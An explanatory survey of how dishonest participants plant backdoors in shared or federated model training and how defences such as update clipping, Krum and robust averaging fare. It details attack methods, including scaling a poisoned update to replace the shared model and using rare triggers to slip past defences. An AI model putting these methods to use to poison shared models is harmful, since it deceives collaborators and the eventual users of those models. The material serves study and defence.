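# Backdoor injection by compromised participants in decentralised model training

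## How training is shared among strangers, and what a backdoor is

In decentralised training, several parties who need not know or trust one another train one machine-learning model together, each contributing computing power, data or both. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input has a certain feature. On all other inputs the model acts normally. Shared training gives a dishonest participant a chance to plant a backdoor, because the others build on work they did not watch.

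People share training for two main reasons. Large language models need more hardware than most groups can afford, and hospitals, banks and law firms hold text that they are not allowed to give to anyone else. Some joint runs admit only approved participants. Others are permissionless, meaning anyone with suitable hardware may join, and in 2026 such runs became large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly trained model with 72 billion weights. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller one, Pluralis-8B, trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards.

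### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers, each containing adjustable numbers called weights. In a training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the layers in order (the forward pass). Each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The computer then compares the model's output with the right answer and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. For a language model, the right answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in the text.

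The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. It works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and an optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A long run repeats this step many thousands of times. Different parties can divide the work in four common ways.

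| What the parties share | A participant holds | A participant sends | A participant can change unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the whole model | The full model and some training data | An update: the change in its weights after local training | Its examples, its training procedure and the update |
| Stages of one model | A few consecutive layers | Activations forward, gradients back | The weights of its layers and the numbers it passes on |
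| Answers for reinforcement learning | A full model, questions and a scoring rule | Written answers | How it produced the answers |
| Adapters, without a server | A frozen model, a small set of extra weights and private data | The extra weights, to its neighbours | Its examples and its training procedure |

### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each participant trains a copy of the whole model on different data. In the strictest form, participants exchange gradients after every step, which is rarely practical outside a data centre. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single exchange for a model with about a billion weights would take tens of minutes over a home connection, while a step in a data centre takes less than a second.

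The usual remedy is to train locally for a long time and exchange rarely. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out the version that many later projects adopted. All *k* participants start from the same weights θ. Participant *i* trains alone for *H* steps, arrives at weights θᵢ, and sends the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the update, which some papers call a pseudo-gradient. Aggregation, the rule for combining the updates, is here a plain average:

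Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

A second optimiser applies Δ to the shared weights, and all participants resume training from the result. With eight participants and 500 local steps between exchanges, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. If the second optimiser only subtracts the average, DiLoCo becomes federated averaging, the standard method of federated learning. In federated learning, phones or institutions train a common model without sharing their data.

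Infrequent exchange weakens security because each update combines hundreds of training steps into one long list of numbers, and the other participants cannot tell from it which examples or procedure produced it. An attacker can exploit this in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training examples and otherwise trains as agreed. In model poisoning, the attacker also alters the training procedure or the update itself. According to the attack taxonomy by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), data poisoning can affect every kind of learning, while model poisoning is most common in federated learning and in supply chains, where a supplier delivers a finished component.

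Pipeline parallelism is used for models that are too large for any one participant's hardware. The organisers divide the model's layers into consecutive stages and give each stage to different participants. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) described pipeline parallelism as the main technique for decentralised training. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, each with several workers, and no party ever held the full weights. A participant running a middle stage sees neither the input text nor the output text. The other participants have little to compare its work with, because only workers who run the same stage do comparable work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that averaging the outputs of different stages makes no sense, since they come from different layers.

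Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its good outputs. In the variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of answers to one question and a simple rule gives each answer a reward *r*, for instance 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. The training signal for answer *i* is its reward relative to the group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a decentralised form in which participants exchange only the text of the answers, score them on their own machines and update their own models. Everyone can read the text, but the rule checks only part of it. Since the same Aᵢ applies to every word of an answer, training also reinforces words that the rule never looked at.

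The last arrangement is used in fine-tuning, the shorter training that fits a finished model to a particular use. Participants train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and an inner width of 8, the participant trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) consider organisations that share such adapters without a central server. In every round, each organisation trains its adapter on private data, sends it to its neighbours in a fixed network, and averages the adapters it receives with its own. An honest participant that averages in a backdoored adapter takes on part of the backdoor and passes it on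 in the next round, so the attacker can reach organisations it has no contact with.

A single provider hired to do all the training, by contrast, controls the code, the computation and the returned weights, and no honest contributions dilute its influence. NIST mentions outsourced training as a case in which an attacker could plant a backdoor through the source code or even the model's structure. However, the customer knows whom it hired and what it ordered, and can in principle check the work against the order.

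### Backdoor, trigger and sabotage

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that activates it. NIST traces the first backdoor attack of this type to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the class the attacker had chosen. In a mild example from Biswas and colleagues, a language model helpfully answers a question about the advantages of digital technology in the classroom, but politely declines if the same question contains a certain made-up word. Cautious chatbots also refuse some questions, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack.

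Someone has to put the trigger into the input. If the trigger is a made-up word, that person will usually be the attacker, who then needs access to the deployed model as well as to its training. If the trigger is an ordinary word or topic, unsuspecting users will set off the backdoor themselves.

Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model can show the same behaviour without an attack. Biswas and colleagues' models refused about 5% of the test prompts with no attacker present. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model honestly on financial conversations, and it still answered about 20% of the unsafe requests in their test. The definition of success also varies.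 One attack in *Hail to the Thief* teaches honest participants' models to insert a harmless phrase into their solutions to mathematics problems in general. A high rate there means that the behaviour spread, but the attack is not a backdoor in the strict sense because no rare trigger keeps the behaviour hidden.

Sabotage instead aims to make the whole model worse or to stop the run. Dolatabadi and colleagues made a quarter of the workers at each stage malicious. When these workers sent zeros in place of their activations and nobody checked, the final loss on held-out text rose from 3.82 to 11.76, which anyone monitoring the loss would notice. Adding random noise to the activations had a milder effect, raising the loss only to 3.89, but sabotage that doesn't change the loss at all has largely failed.

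A backdoor can succeed completely and leave the loss where it was. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the test texts contains the trigger. The average loss is then

L = (1 − p) × L(without trigger) + p × L(with trigger).

If one test text in a million contains the trigger, and the loss on that text is 10 points higher than it should be, the average loss rises by 0.00001. If no test text contains the trigger, the average does not change. Ersoy and colleagues found that validation loss hardly changed while the model learned the backdoor. For the same reason, proving that training still converges under attack does not prove that the model is free of backdoors. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who prove convergence for their own defence, list backdoors as a separate threat that they do not address.

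### What each attack assumes

Every published attack or defence rests on a threat model. This is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and what the defender can see. Results from different threat models are hard to compare, and the compromised share, which is the number people quote most, causes the most confusion.

An attacker's share can mean its share of participants or its share of the contributions that enter the model. These could differ in the Covenant-72B run, where a validator chose which participants' updates to include in each round. Even a clear count can mislead. Ersoy and colleagues divided a model into four stages with one participant each and gave the attacker the second stage. The attacker was only a quarter of the participants, but it controlled that whole stage, with no honest worker beside it. Similarly, when four participants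 share answers and each chooses its own questions, a dishonest one supplies a quarter of all answers but every answer to its own questions. In a network of neighbours, one attacker among sixteen participants is a third of the neighbourhood of anyone who has only three neighbours.

Defenders therefore often assume an honest majority in each stage or neighbourhood, which is a much stronger assumption than an honest majority overall. Take 128 workers, 32 of them malicious, and assign them at random to sixteen stages of eight. On average, one or two of the stages will have at least four malicious workers, so that the honest ones are no longer a majority there. In their main experiments Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided this by placing exactly two attackers in every stage. They also derived a condition for random assignment. With *p* stages of *d* workers each, every stage keeps its honest majority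 with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers is no more than

dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

With sixteen stages of 100 workers each and a 1% risk of failure, this allows 492 attackers among the 1,600 workers, or about 31%. With eight workers per stage, the expression is negative, so the condition provides no guarantee.

In distributed systems, a participant is Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, through fault or malice. Dolatabadi and colleagues list eight papers on Byzantine participants in training, with assumed Byzantine shares between 19% and 47%. These figures should not be applied to backdoors. According to NIST, attacks that degrade a federated model usually need a large percentage of the participants, whereas many of the backdoor experiments use a single attacker.

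The attacker's position matters as well as its share, including which stage it runs or who its neighbours are. What the attacker knows also matters. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, black-box if it can at most send queries, and grey-box if it falls in between. Joining a shared run usually gives an attacker a good deal of knowledge, since a participant in data parallelism must have the model to train it. The attackers in Biswas and colleagues' study know the network, the defence and each other, but not the honest participants' data. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker knows the original model and exactly which layers it will receive.

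NIST reports that most backdoors in federated learning fade if the compromised participants stop participating regularly. An attack that needs every round is therefore a weaker threat in a run where machines come and go, such as Pluralis-8B, which had 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Several attackers may also coordinate. Dolatabadi and colleagues first assumed that attackers did not coordinate, then found that their defence held up until about 60% of the malicious workers acted together. Another assumption is how rare the trigger is. A rare trigger is harder to find by testing, but it gives the attacker fewer occasions to use the backdoor.

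Finally, a defence depends on what the defender can inspect. The Covenant-72B validator can examine each update and measure the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying it. This catches useless or damaging work but would miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the batch. A participant that receives an adapter can also query the model, but does not know which trigger word to try. Between pipeline stages, a defender can inspect only activations and gradients, and the checks used by Dolatabadi and colleagues flag unusual values in these, regardless of the text they represent.

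## Federated learning: one participant replaces the shared model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one dishonest participant could replace the shared model with a backdoored one in a single round of training. Their attacker fully controls its own device, including the data, the training procedure and the update it sends, but not the server that combines the updates or the honest participants. Researchers have since argued about how often an attacker would be in that position and how easily the server could prevent the replacement.

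### How an enlarged update gets through the average

In each round, the server picks *m* of the *n* participants at random and sends them the current shared model G. Participant *i* trains on its private data, arrives at a local model Lᵢ and sends back the update Lᵢ − G. The server then computes

new G = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)],

where η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves in a round. If η equals n/m, the new model is the plain average of the local models.

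Suppose there are 100 participants, the server picks ten of them, and η is 1. The server then adds one hundredth of each update to the shared model. Suppose also that one weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.70 in the model the attacker wants to install. An attacker who only poisons its data sends a change of 0.20, which moves the shared weight to 0.502. The next few rounds of honest training easily undo a shift that small. If the attacker multiplies its change by 100 and sends 20 instead, the shared weight moves to 0.70, plus or minus the small changes from the other nine participants. When the attacker does this for every weight, its model replaces the shared one, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the method model replacement.

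In general, an attacker who wants the shared model to become X sends

(n/η) × (X − G).

Model replacement works only if the honest updates sum to nearly zero. This is roughly true late in training, when the model has little left to learn and the differences between participants cancel out. The attacker also needs to know or estimate the scaling factor n/η, although a smaller factor, which only partly replaces the model, often gave a high success rate too.

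Averaging dilutes an update less when there are fewer participants. In a plain average over eight participants, the number in the DiLoCo experiment, each update counts for an eighth even if the attacker doesn't enlarge it. Some servers also weight each update by the number of training examples the participant reports, so an attacker could gain influence by overstating that number. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, gives all updates equal weight.

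### Cars as birds, and eight users among 80,000

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment followed the example above, with 100 participants, ten per round and an enlargement factor of 100. The model had 2.7 million weights and was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted it to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were in front of a striped wall. Such a trigger can occur in an unaltered photograph. Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature.

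One enlarged update in one round brought the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Training on poisoned data without enlarging the update failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same contrast on four image datasets, using small pixel patterns as triggers. The success rate stayed below 3% without enlargement and came close to 100% with it.

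The second experiment concerned next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard. The model was an LSTM, an older type of language network, with 10 million weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained it on Reddit posts, treating each of 83,293 users as a participant and picking 100 per round. The attacker taught it to suggest a particular word, such as a brand name, after a particular sentence opening. A single enlarged update again raised the backdoor's success rate to nearly 100%. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once, each with at least 90% success, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

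An attacker who controls several participants is more likely to have one selected in any round. In the image task, an attacker controlling 1% of participants did as well as ordinary data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, 8 participants out of 80,000 achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. To match this, data poisoning would need 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results. Enlarging the updates therefore cut the number of participants needed at least fiftyfold.

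With eight attackers among 80,000 users and 100 users selected per round, one of them takes part in about one round in a hundred. The average reached 50% only because the backdoor stayed in the model between those rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controls fewer than 1% of participants can keep a backdoor in place indefinitely without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

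### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

In federated learning, the server may not be able to inspect individual updates, so it can miss even one that is a hundred times larger than it should be. Someone who sees an update can partly reconstruct the private data behind it. To protect that data, a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the simplest version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the two updates are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 40, the server receives 43 and −35, which add up to the correct total of 8 without revealing either update.

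Secure aggregation hides every participant's update, including an attacker's, so the server cannot see that one contribution was abnormal or find out afterwards who sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not think that giving up secure aggregation would solve the problem, because honest participants have very different data and so send very different updates. They also showed that an attacker who knows how the server looks for anomalies can often make a backdoored update resemble an honest one.

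It is less clear how many real systems hide their updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industrial platforms for federated learning. Five of them offer no secure aggregation, although three of those five support other forms of encrypted computation. An open pretraining run on public text has no private data to protect, and the Covenant-72B validator can examine every update.

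### Limiting the size of updates

If the server can see the updates, it can shrink any that are too large. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this remedy. The server measures the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and compares it with a limit M:

update used = update / max(1, length / M).

An update shorter than M passes unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length M.

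The experiments trained a small image network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. In every round the server picked 30 people, and the attacker tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a length below 2. With M, the limit on update length, set to 3, one attacker among the thirty could move the shared model by no more than 3/30 = 0.1 in a round. This limit stopped the attack, even though the attacker took part in every round and knew the limit, and accuracy on the main task hardly changed. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but it worked much better when the server also added a little random noise to the model.

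Sun and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs to control many participants to have reasonable success, since even without a defence the attack weakened when the attacker's share fell below 1%. Their test was harder for the attacker than the 2018 one in one important respect, because honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, and training on these worked directly against the backdoor.

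Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried size limits and noise, with less encouraging results. In their word-prediction task, the attack still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in each round. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much worse at ordinary prediction. The type of data probably explains part of the disagreement. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a size limit reduced the success rate from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10, but only to 60–70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments.

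The number of rounds in which the attacker can take part matters even more. Dao and colleagues ran a one-round attack with an enlarged update on CIFAR-10 and measured 99.4% success under plain averaging and 0% with a limit on update size. They then gave the attacker ten of the 100 participants and let it send poisoned updates of ordinary size whenever the server picked one of them, over 300 rounds. The success rate was 58% under plain averaging and 49% with the size limit. On a set of handwritten characters, the limit made no useful difference (65% without it, 67% with it). A size limit is therefore a good defence against model replacement but a poor one against an attacker who can take part repeatedly, because it does not reduce updates of normal size.

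Size limits also conflict with secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing individual updates and therefore from measuring them. Each participant would have to apply the limit itself and prove it had done so without revealing the update. Cryptographic proofs of this kind exist, but Sun and colleagues described making them efficient enough for federated learning as an open research problem.

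### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied to Sun and colleagues by changing what the attacker teaches the model. They chose inputs that an unattacked model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in anyone's data. In one of their five tasks, the attacker taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label one airline's planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours, so honest participants had no examples to correct the mistake. In other tasks, the rare inputs were an old Swedish style of handwriting and tweets about one film director.

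Across the five tasks, these backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were dishonest. An attacker that altered only its training data could get past the size limit, probably by adding a little of the backdoor each time it took part. An attacker that also controlled the training procedure could get past all five defences that Wang and colleagues tried.

They tested their explanation by giving some of the rare images, correctly labelled, to honest participants. The more of these images the honest participants held, the weaker the attack became, although it remained fairly strong when they held half. This result fits Sun and colleagues' experiment, where honest users had correct examples and the attack was easier to stop. A defender could in principle weaken an attack by collecting correct examples of whatever the attacker has targeted, but usually does not know what that is.

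Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such backdoors. Image classifiers are known to make mistakes when someone changes an input very slightly in the right way. Suppose that changes no larger than ε are enough to produce the attacker's labels on *k* rare inputs. Under certain conditions, there is then a backdoored version of the model that behaves as before on all the normal inputs and differs from the original, in one layer, by at most

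ε √k / ρ,

where ρ measures how distinct the layer's activations are for different inputs. If ε is small, the backdoor may need only a small change of weights, which a size limit would let through. But one of the conditions is that the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs to preserve. Large training sets violate it, so the theorem gives a reason for concern and no guarantee that an attacker will succeed.

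Stricter defences disadvantaged honest participants with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave one honest participant 588 correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes. Krum, a rule that accepts only the update closest to the others, kept the attacker out but also rejected this participant, and the shared model then did badly on that participant's photographs. Adding noise lowered the model's accuracy at recognising the attacker's chosen planes as aeroplanes more than its accuracy on aeroplanes in general.

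Later tests only partly confirm that rare inputs work better for the attacker. On handwritten characters, Dao and colleagues measured 92% success for a rare-input backdoor and 65% for a fixed pixel pattern, both under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was more successful, at 58% compared with 47% for the rare inputs.

### Fading after the attacker leaves

A backdoor fades as honest participants keep training the model and their updates overwrite the weights that produce it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that how long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on when the attack happens. Early in training, honest updates are large and point in similar directions because the model is still learning patterns common to everyone's data, so they soon erase a backdoor. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel out, and a backdoor can remain for a long time.

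Rare triggers also help a backdoor last. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the weights were in a table with one entry per dictionary word, and participants changed only the entries for words in their own posts. Few other participants therefore changed the weights used by a backdoor with an unusual trigger sentence. Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner, although even a fairly poor one remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

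Fading is hard to predict from one dataset to another. Nguyen and colleagues followed their one-round attacks for 100 rounds. The success rate fell towards zero on three of the four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it dropped, began to rise again after about 20 rounds, and ended near 70%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen a similar dip and recovery on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that honest training first moves the model away from the attacker's exact solution, then often settles on another solution that also contains the backdoor, because the attack has shifted the starting point.

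Dao and colleagues found that, after repeated attacks with a fixed pattern stopped, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 of the 300 rounds they observed on CIFAR-10, but for only 48 on handwritten characters. A high server learning rate let the backdoor in faster during the attack, but also let honest updates remove it faster afterwards. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes newer backdoors that last longer after the attacker leaves, though Dao and colleagues found that two such methods worked well only if the compromised participants shared the same data.

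Fading also depends on continued training. A keyboard model that phones keep updating goes through many more honest rounds, though the attacker also gets more chances to interfere. If the organisers stop training and publish the final weights, a backdoor inserted shortly before the end has no time to fade.

### Which compromised shares are realistic

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that attack papers assumed far too many dishonest participants, often up to 25%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked ones, and then avoid detection while keeping up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% of participants realistic for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model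 poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

At these shares, they found that a simple size limit worked as well as more elaborate defences, and that the attacks reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, they tested only sabotage, known as untargeted poisoning. An untargeted attacker has to outweigh the honest participants on the task they are all training for, and in most rounds the server picks no dishonest participants. A backdoor attacker needs one good opportunity and a trigger on which honest participants have little data. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, the eight users out of 80,000 were 0.01% of the total. The finding that attacks do little damage therefore doesn't apply to backdoors, although the argument about cost does.

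A small percentage of participants can also be a large number of devices. In an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the price above, before any engineering work.

Chen and colleagues' 2026 study brought the question back to backdoors. They criticised attack papers for assuming that the attacker can take part whenever it likes. If the server picks ten of 100 participants at random, an attacker must control 71 of them to be 99% certain of having at least four in a given round. In their tests, between 1% and 10% of participants were dishonest, selection was random, and the attacker could not enlarge its updates. Under these conditions, results varied much more between datasets and from round to round. Several attacks that had looked strong either lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal performance.

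Chen and colleagues excluded enlargement partly because they found it can significantly reduce normal accuracy, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such loss. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) also regard model replacement as less realistic than repeated poisoned updates, but add that a backdoor from a single attacker who sends ordinary updates may gradually vanish. Even so, the two attempts to define realistic conditions differ widely, since the smallest share of compromised participants that Chen and colleagues tested is a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning.

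In vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different information about the same people, attacks have also turned out weaker than reported. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) compared attacks under the same conditions and found that three of them succeeded less than 30% of the time on CIFAR-10, although earlier papers had often reported more than 80%.

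Most of this evidence comes from small models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 15 poisoning attacks with 17 defences, but only on two fairly small image networks. Dao and colleagues used only models with fewer than 20 million weights, whereas Covenant-72B has at least 3,600 times as many. Chen and colleagues included transformers, the type of network used in current language models, but tested them on short classification tasks. Researchers working on larger language models, such as Biswas and colleagues, have studied shared adapters instead.

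The share of participants an attacker could realistically control also depends on who may join and how many do. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume systems with thousands to billions of devices, where the operator keeps out fake accounts and the attacker must buy phones or take over other people's. A permissionless run can be much smaller, and an attacker can join it openly with their own hardware. Each of the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B was 0.3% of the total, thirty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

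## Robust averaging: what its guarantees cover

Besides shrinking long updates, a server that sees every update can stop using a plain average, which a single participant can set to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. An attacker who knows the other updates can send one that cancels them and adds the result it wants. Model replacement is an approximate version of this attack, in which the honest updates nearly cancel each other out.

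Researchers have designed many rules that limit a dishonest minority's influence, often with a proof that training still converges. These proofs cover the model's average loss, so they give little assurance against backdoors, although some of the rules stop some backdoors in practice.

### Four replacements for the average

Suppose five participants send updates, and their values for one weight are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 10. The 10 comes from an attacker. The four honest values average 1.275.

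| Rule | What the server does with the five values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all five | 3.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value | 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, averages the rest | 1.37 |
| Krum | Takes the value with the closest neighbours | 1.2 |
| Clipping around the last result | Limits how far each value can pull the previous result, here 1.2 | 1.36 |

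*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean, which both combine participants' updates one weight at a time. The combined update can therefore take one weight from one participant and the next from another. For the trimmed mean, the server also has to decide in advance how many values to drop at each end.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and accepts the one with the lowest score. If there are *n* participants and at most *f* are Byzantine, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to it. Krum ignores more distant updates because an extreme value could otherwise distort every score. In the example, each value's score uses its two nearest neighbours. For 1.2 these are 1.3 and 1.0, so its score is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The other honest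 values score between 0.10 and 0.25, and the attacker's scores 146. Because Krum discards every update but one, Blanchard and colleagues also describe a version, often called Multi-Krum, that selects several updates and averages them.

All three rules process each round separately. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that any rule that ignores earlier rounds can leave an error that further training cannot remove. A small shift in the same direction every round is hard to distinguish from noise in any single round, but the shifts add up.

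Their remedy begins with the participants, who send a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum, in place of the latest gradient:

new momentum = (1 − β) × gradient + β × old momentum.

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise in the honest gradients largely cancels, while a steady push remains and becomes easier to see. The server then starts from the previous round's result *v* and computes

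new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖),

where mᵢ is participant *i*'s momentum and τ is the furthest that any participant may pull. In the table, *v* is 1.2 and τ is 0.5. The attacker's difference of 8.8 shrinks to 0.5, the honest differences pass unchanged, and the result is 1.36. This is close to the size limit that Sun and colleagues tested, except that the server measures each contribution from where the group went last time.

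### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume an honest majority among the participants whose updates the server combines. Krum's condition is slightly stricter. It requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* is the number of attackers and *n* the number of participants, so it allows up to three attackers among ten participants and none among four.

The honest updates must also resemble one another. Karimireddy and colleagues put this in a general form. Let ρ² be the largest average squared distance between two honest updates, and δ the Byzantine share of participants. They call a rule robust if its result satisfies

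average squared distance from the honest average ≤ c × δ × ρ²

for some constant *c*. No rule can do fundamentally better, and once δ exceeds one half, the error can be unlimited. For their own clipping rule the proof covers only δ up to 10%, with *c* = 4,000. They did not try to tighten those numbers, and the rule also did well in experiments where 5 to 11 of 25 participants were attackers.

Blanchard and colleagues' similarity condition is strict. With ten participants, two of them attackers, their formula requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical distance between an honest participant's gradient and the true one. Gradients shrink as a model improves, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the average loss is almost flat, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence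 Krum's choice there. Backdoors inserted at this late stage also last longest.

The momentum method also requires that the same participants be Byzantine throughout the run, since a participant's history is useless if an attacker can return under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with identification, which a permissionless run does not require.

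### Why convergence does not exclude a backdoor

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, give a precise version of what such theorems promise. A training method is resilient to *f* misbehaving participants if, on average, it produces a model with

average loss on honest participants' data ≤ lowest possible average loss + ε.

A backdoor that adds *G* to the loss on a share *p* of the honest data adds only *p* × *G* to the average. A model that is otherwise as good as possible therefore still satisfies the guarantee whenever

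p × G ≤ ε.

If ε is 0.01 and the backdoor raises the loss by 10 points, the guarantee allows any trigger that occurs in up to one text in a thousand. Even a perfect guarantee (ε = 0) allows a backdoor whose trigger is a made-up word, because *p* is then zero.

Testing on new data does not change this, because the new data come from the same honest sources and the trigger is just as rare in them. Most earlier theory concerned the loss on the training data, and Boudou and colleagues extended it to data the model has not seen. They proved that, for convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, which neural networks do not have, Byzantine participants can do more harm on unseen data than participants who only poison their data. With 49 attackers among 100 participants, the terms that describe the harm are about 5 for Byzantine participants and 1 for data poisoners, leaving out constant factors.

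In each round, a robust averaging rule still lets the attacker move the result slightly away from the honest average. Honest gradients would correct this shift if it made the whole model worse, but they hardly correct a shift towards a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the honest data.

Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem from the attacks they analyse, and call it an open challenge. Better aggregation rules can restrict what an attacker can do. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that strongly limits how far attackers can shift the result and runs fast enough for large networks, and reports that it neutralised many existing poisoning attacks. The rule's limits also apply to the combined update, and whether a shift of the permitted size is enough for a backdoor depends on the model and the trigger.

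### When a backdoored update stands out

A robust averaging rule can stop a backdoor even if no theorem guarantees it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to change some weights in a way that honest participants have no reason to. The update will stand out if that change is large compared with the normal differences between honest updates. This should be the case when the attacker tries to plant the backdoor in one round, or when it simply trains on poisoned data while the honest participants all have similar clean data.

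Several tests support this. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who only poisoned their data usually produced models far from the shared model, and Krum rejected them. A type of median failed to exclude the same attackers, as did the size limit.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), four participants trained a model that monitors aircraft engines. The attack success rate was 94.9% with plain averaging, 49.8% with the median or the trimmed mean (which are identical for four participants) and 6.4% with Krum. Ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal the backdoor under any of these rules. Krum's theorem does not cover groups of four, so its guarantee does not explain its success here.

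*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) contains the most relevant test for language models. Ten participants fine-tuned adapters for question answering on two models with 7 billion weights each. None was malicious, but some had unknowingly taken poisoned examples from public sources. With plain averaging and 10% of each affected participant's examples poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was below 1% with one affected participant and above 60% with four. Krum kept the rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants were affected, and ordinary accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. A median-based defence did not prevent the rise.

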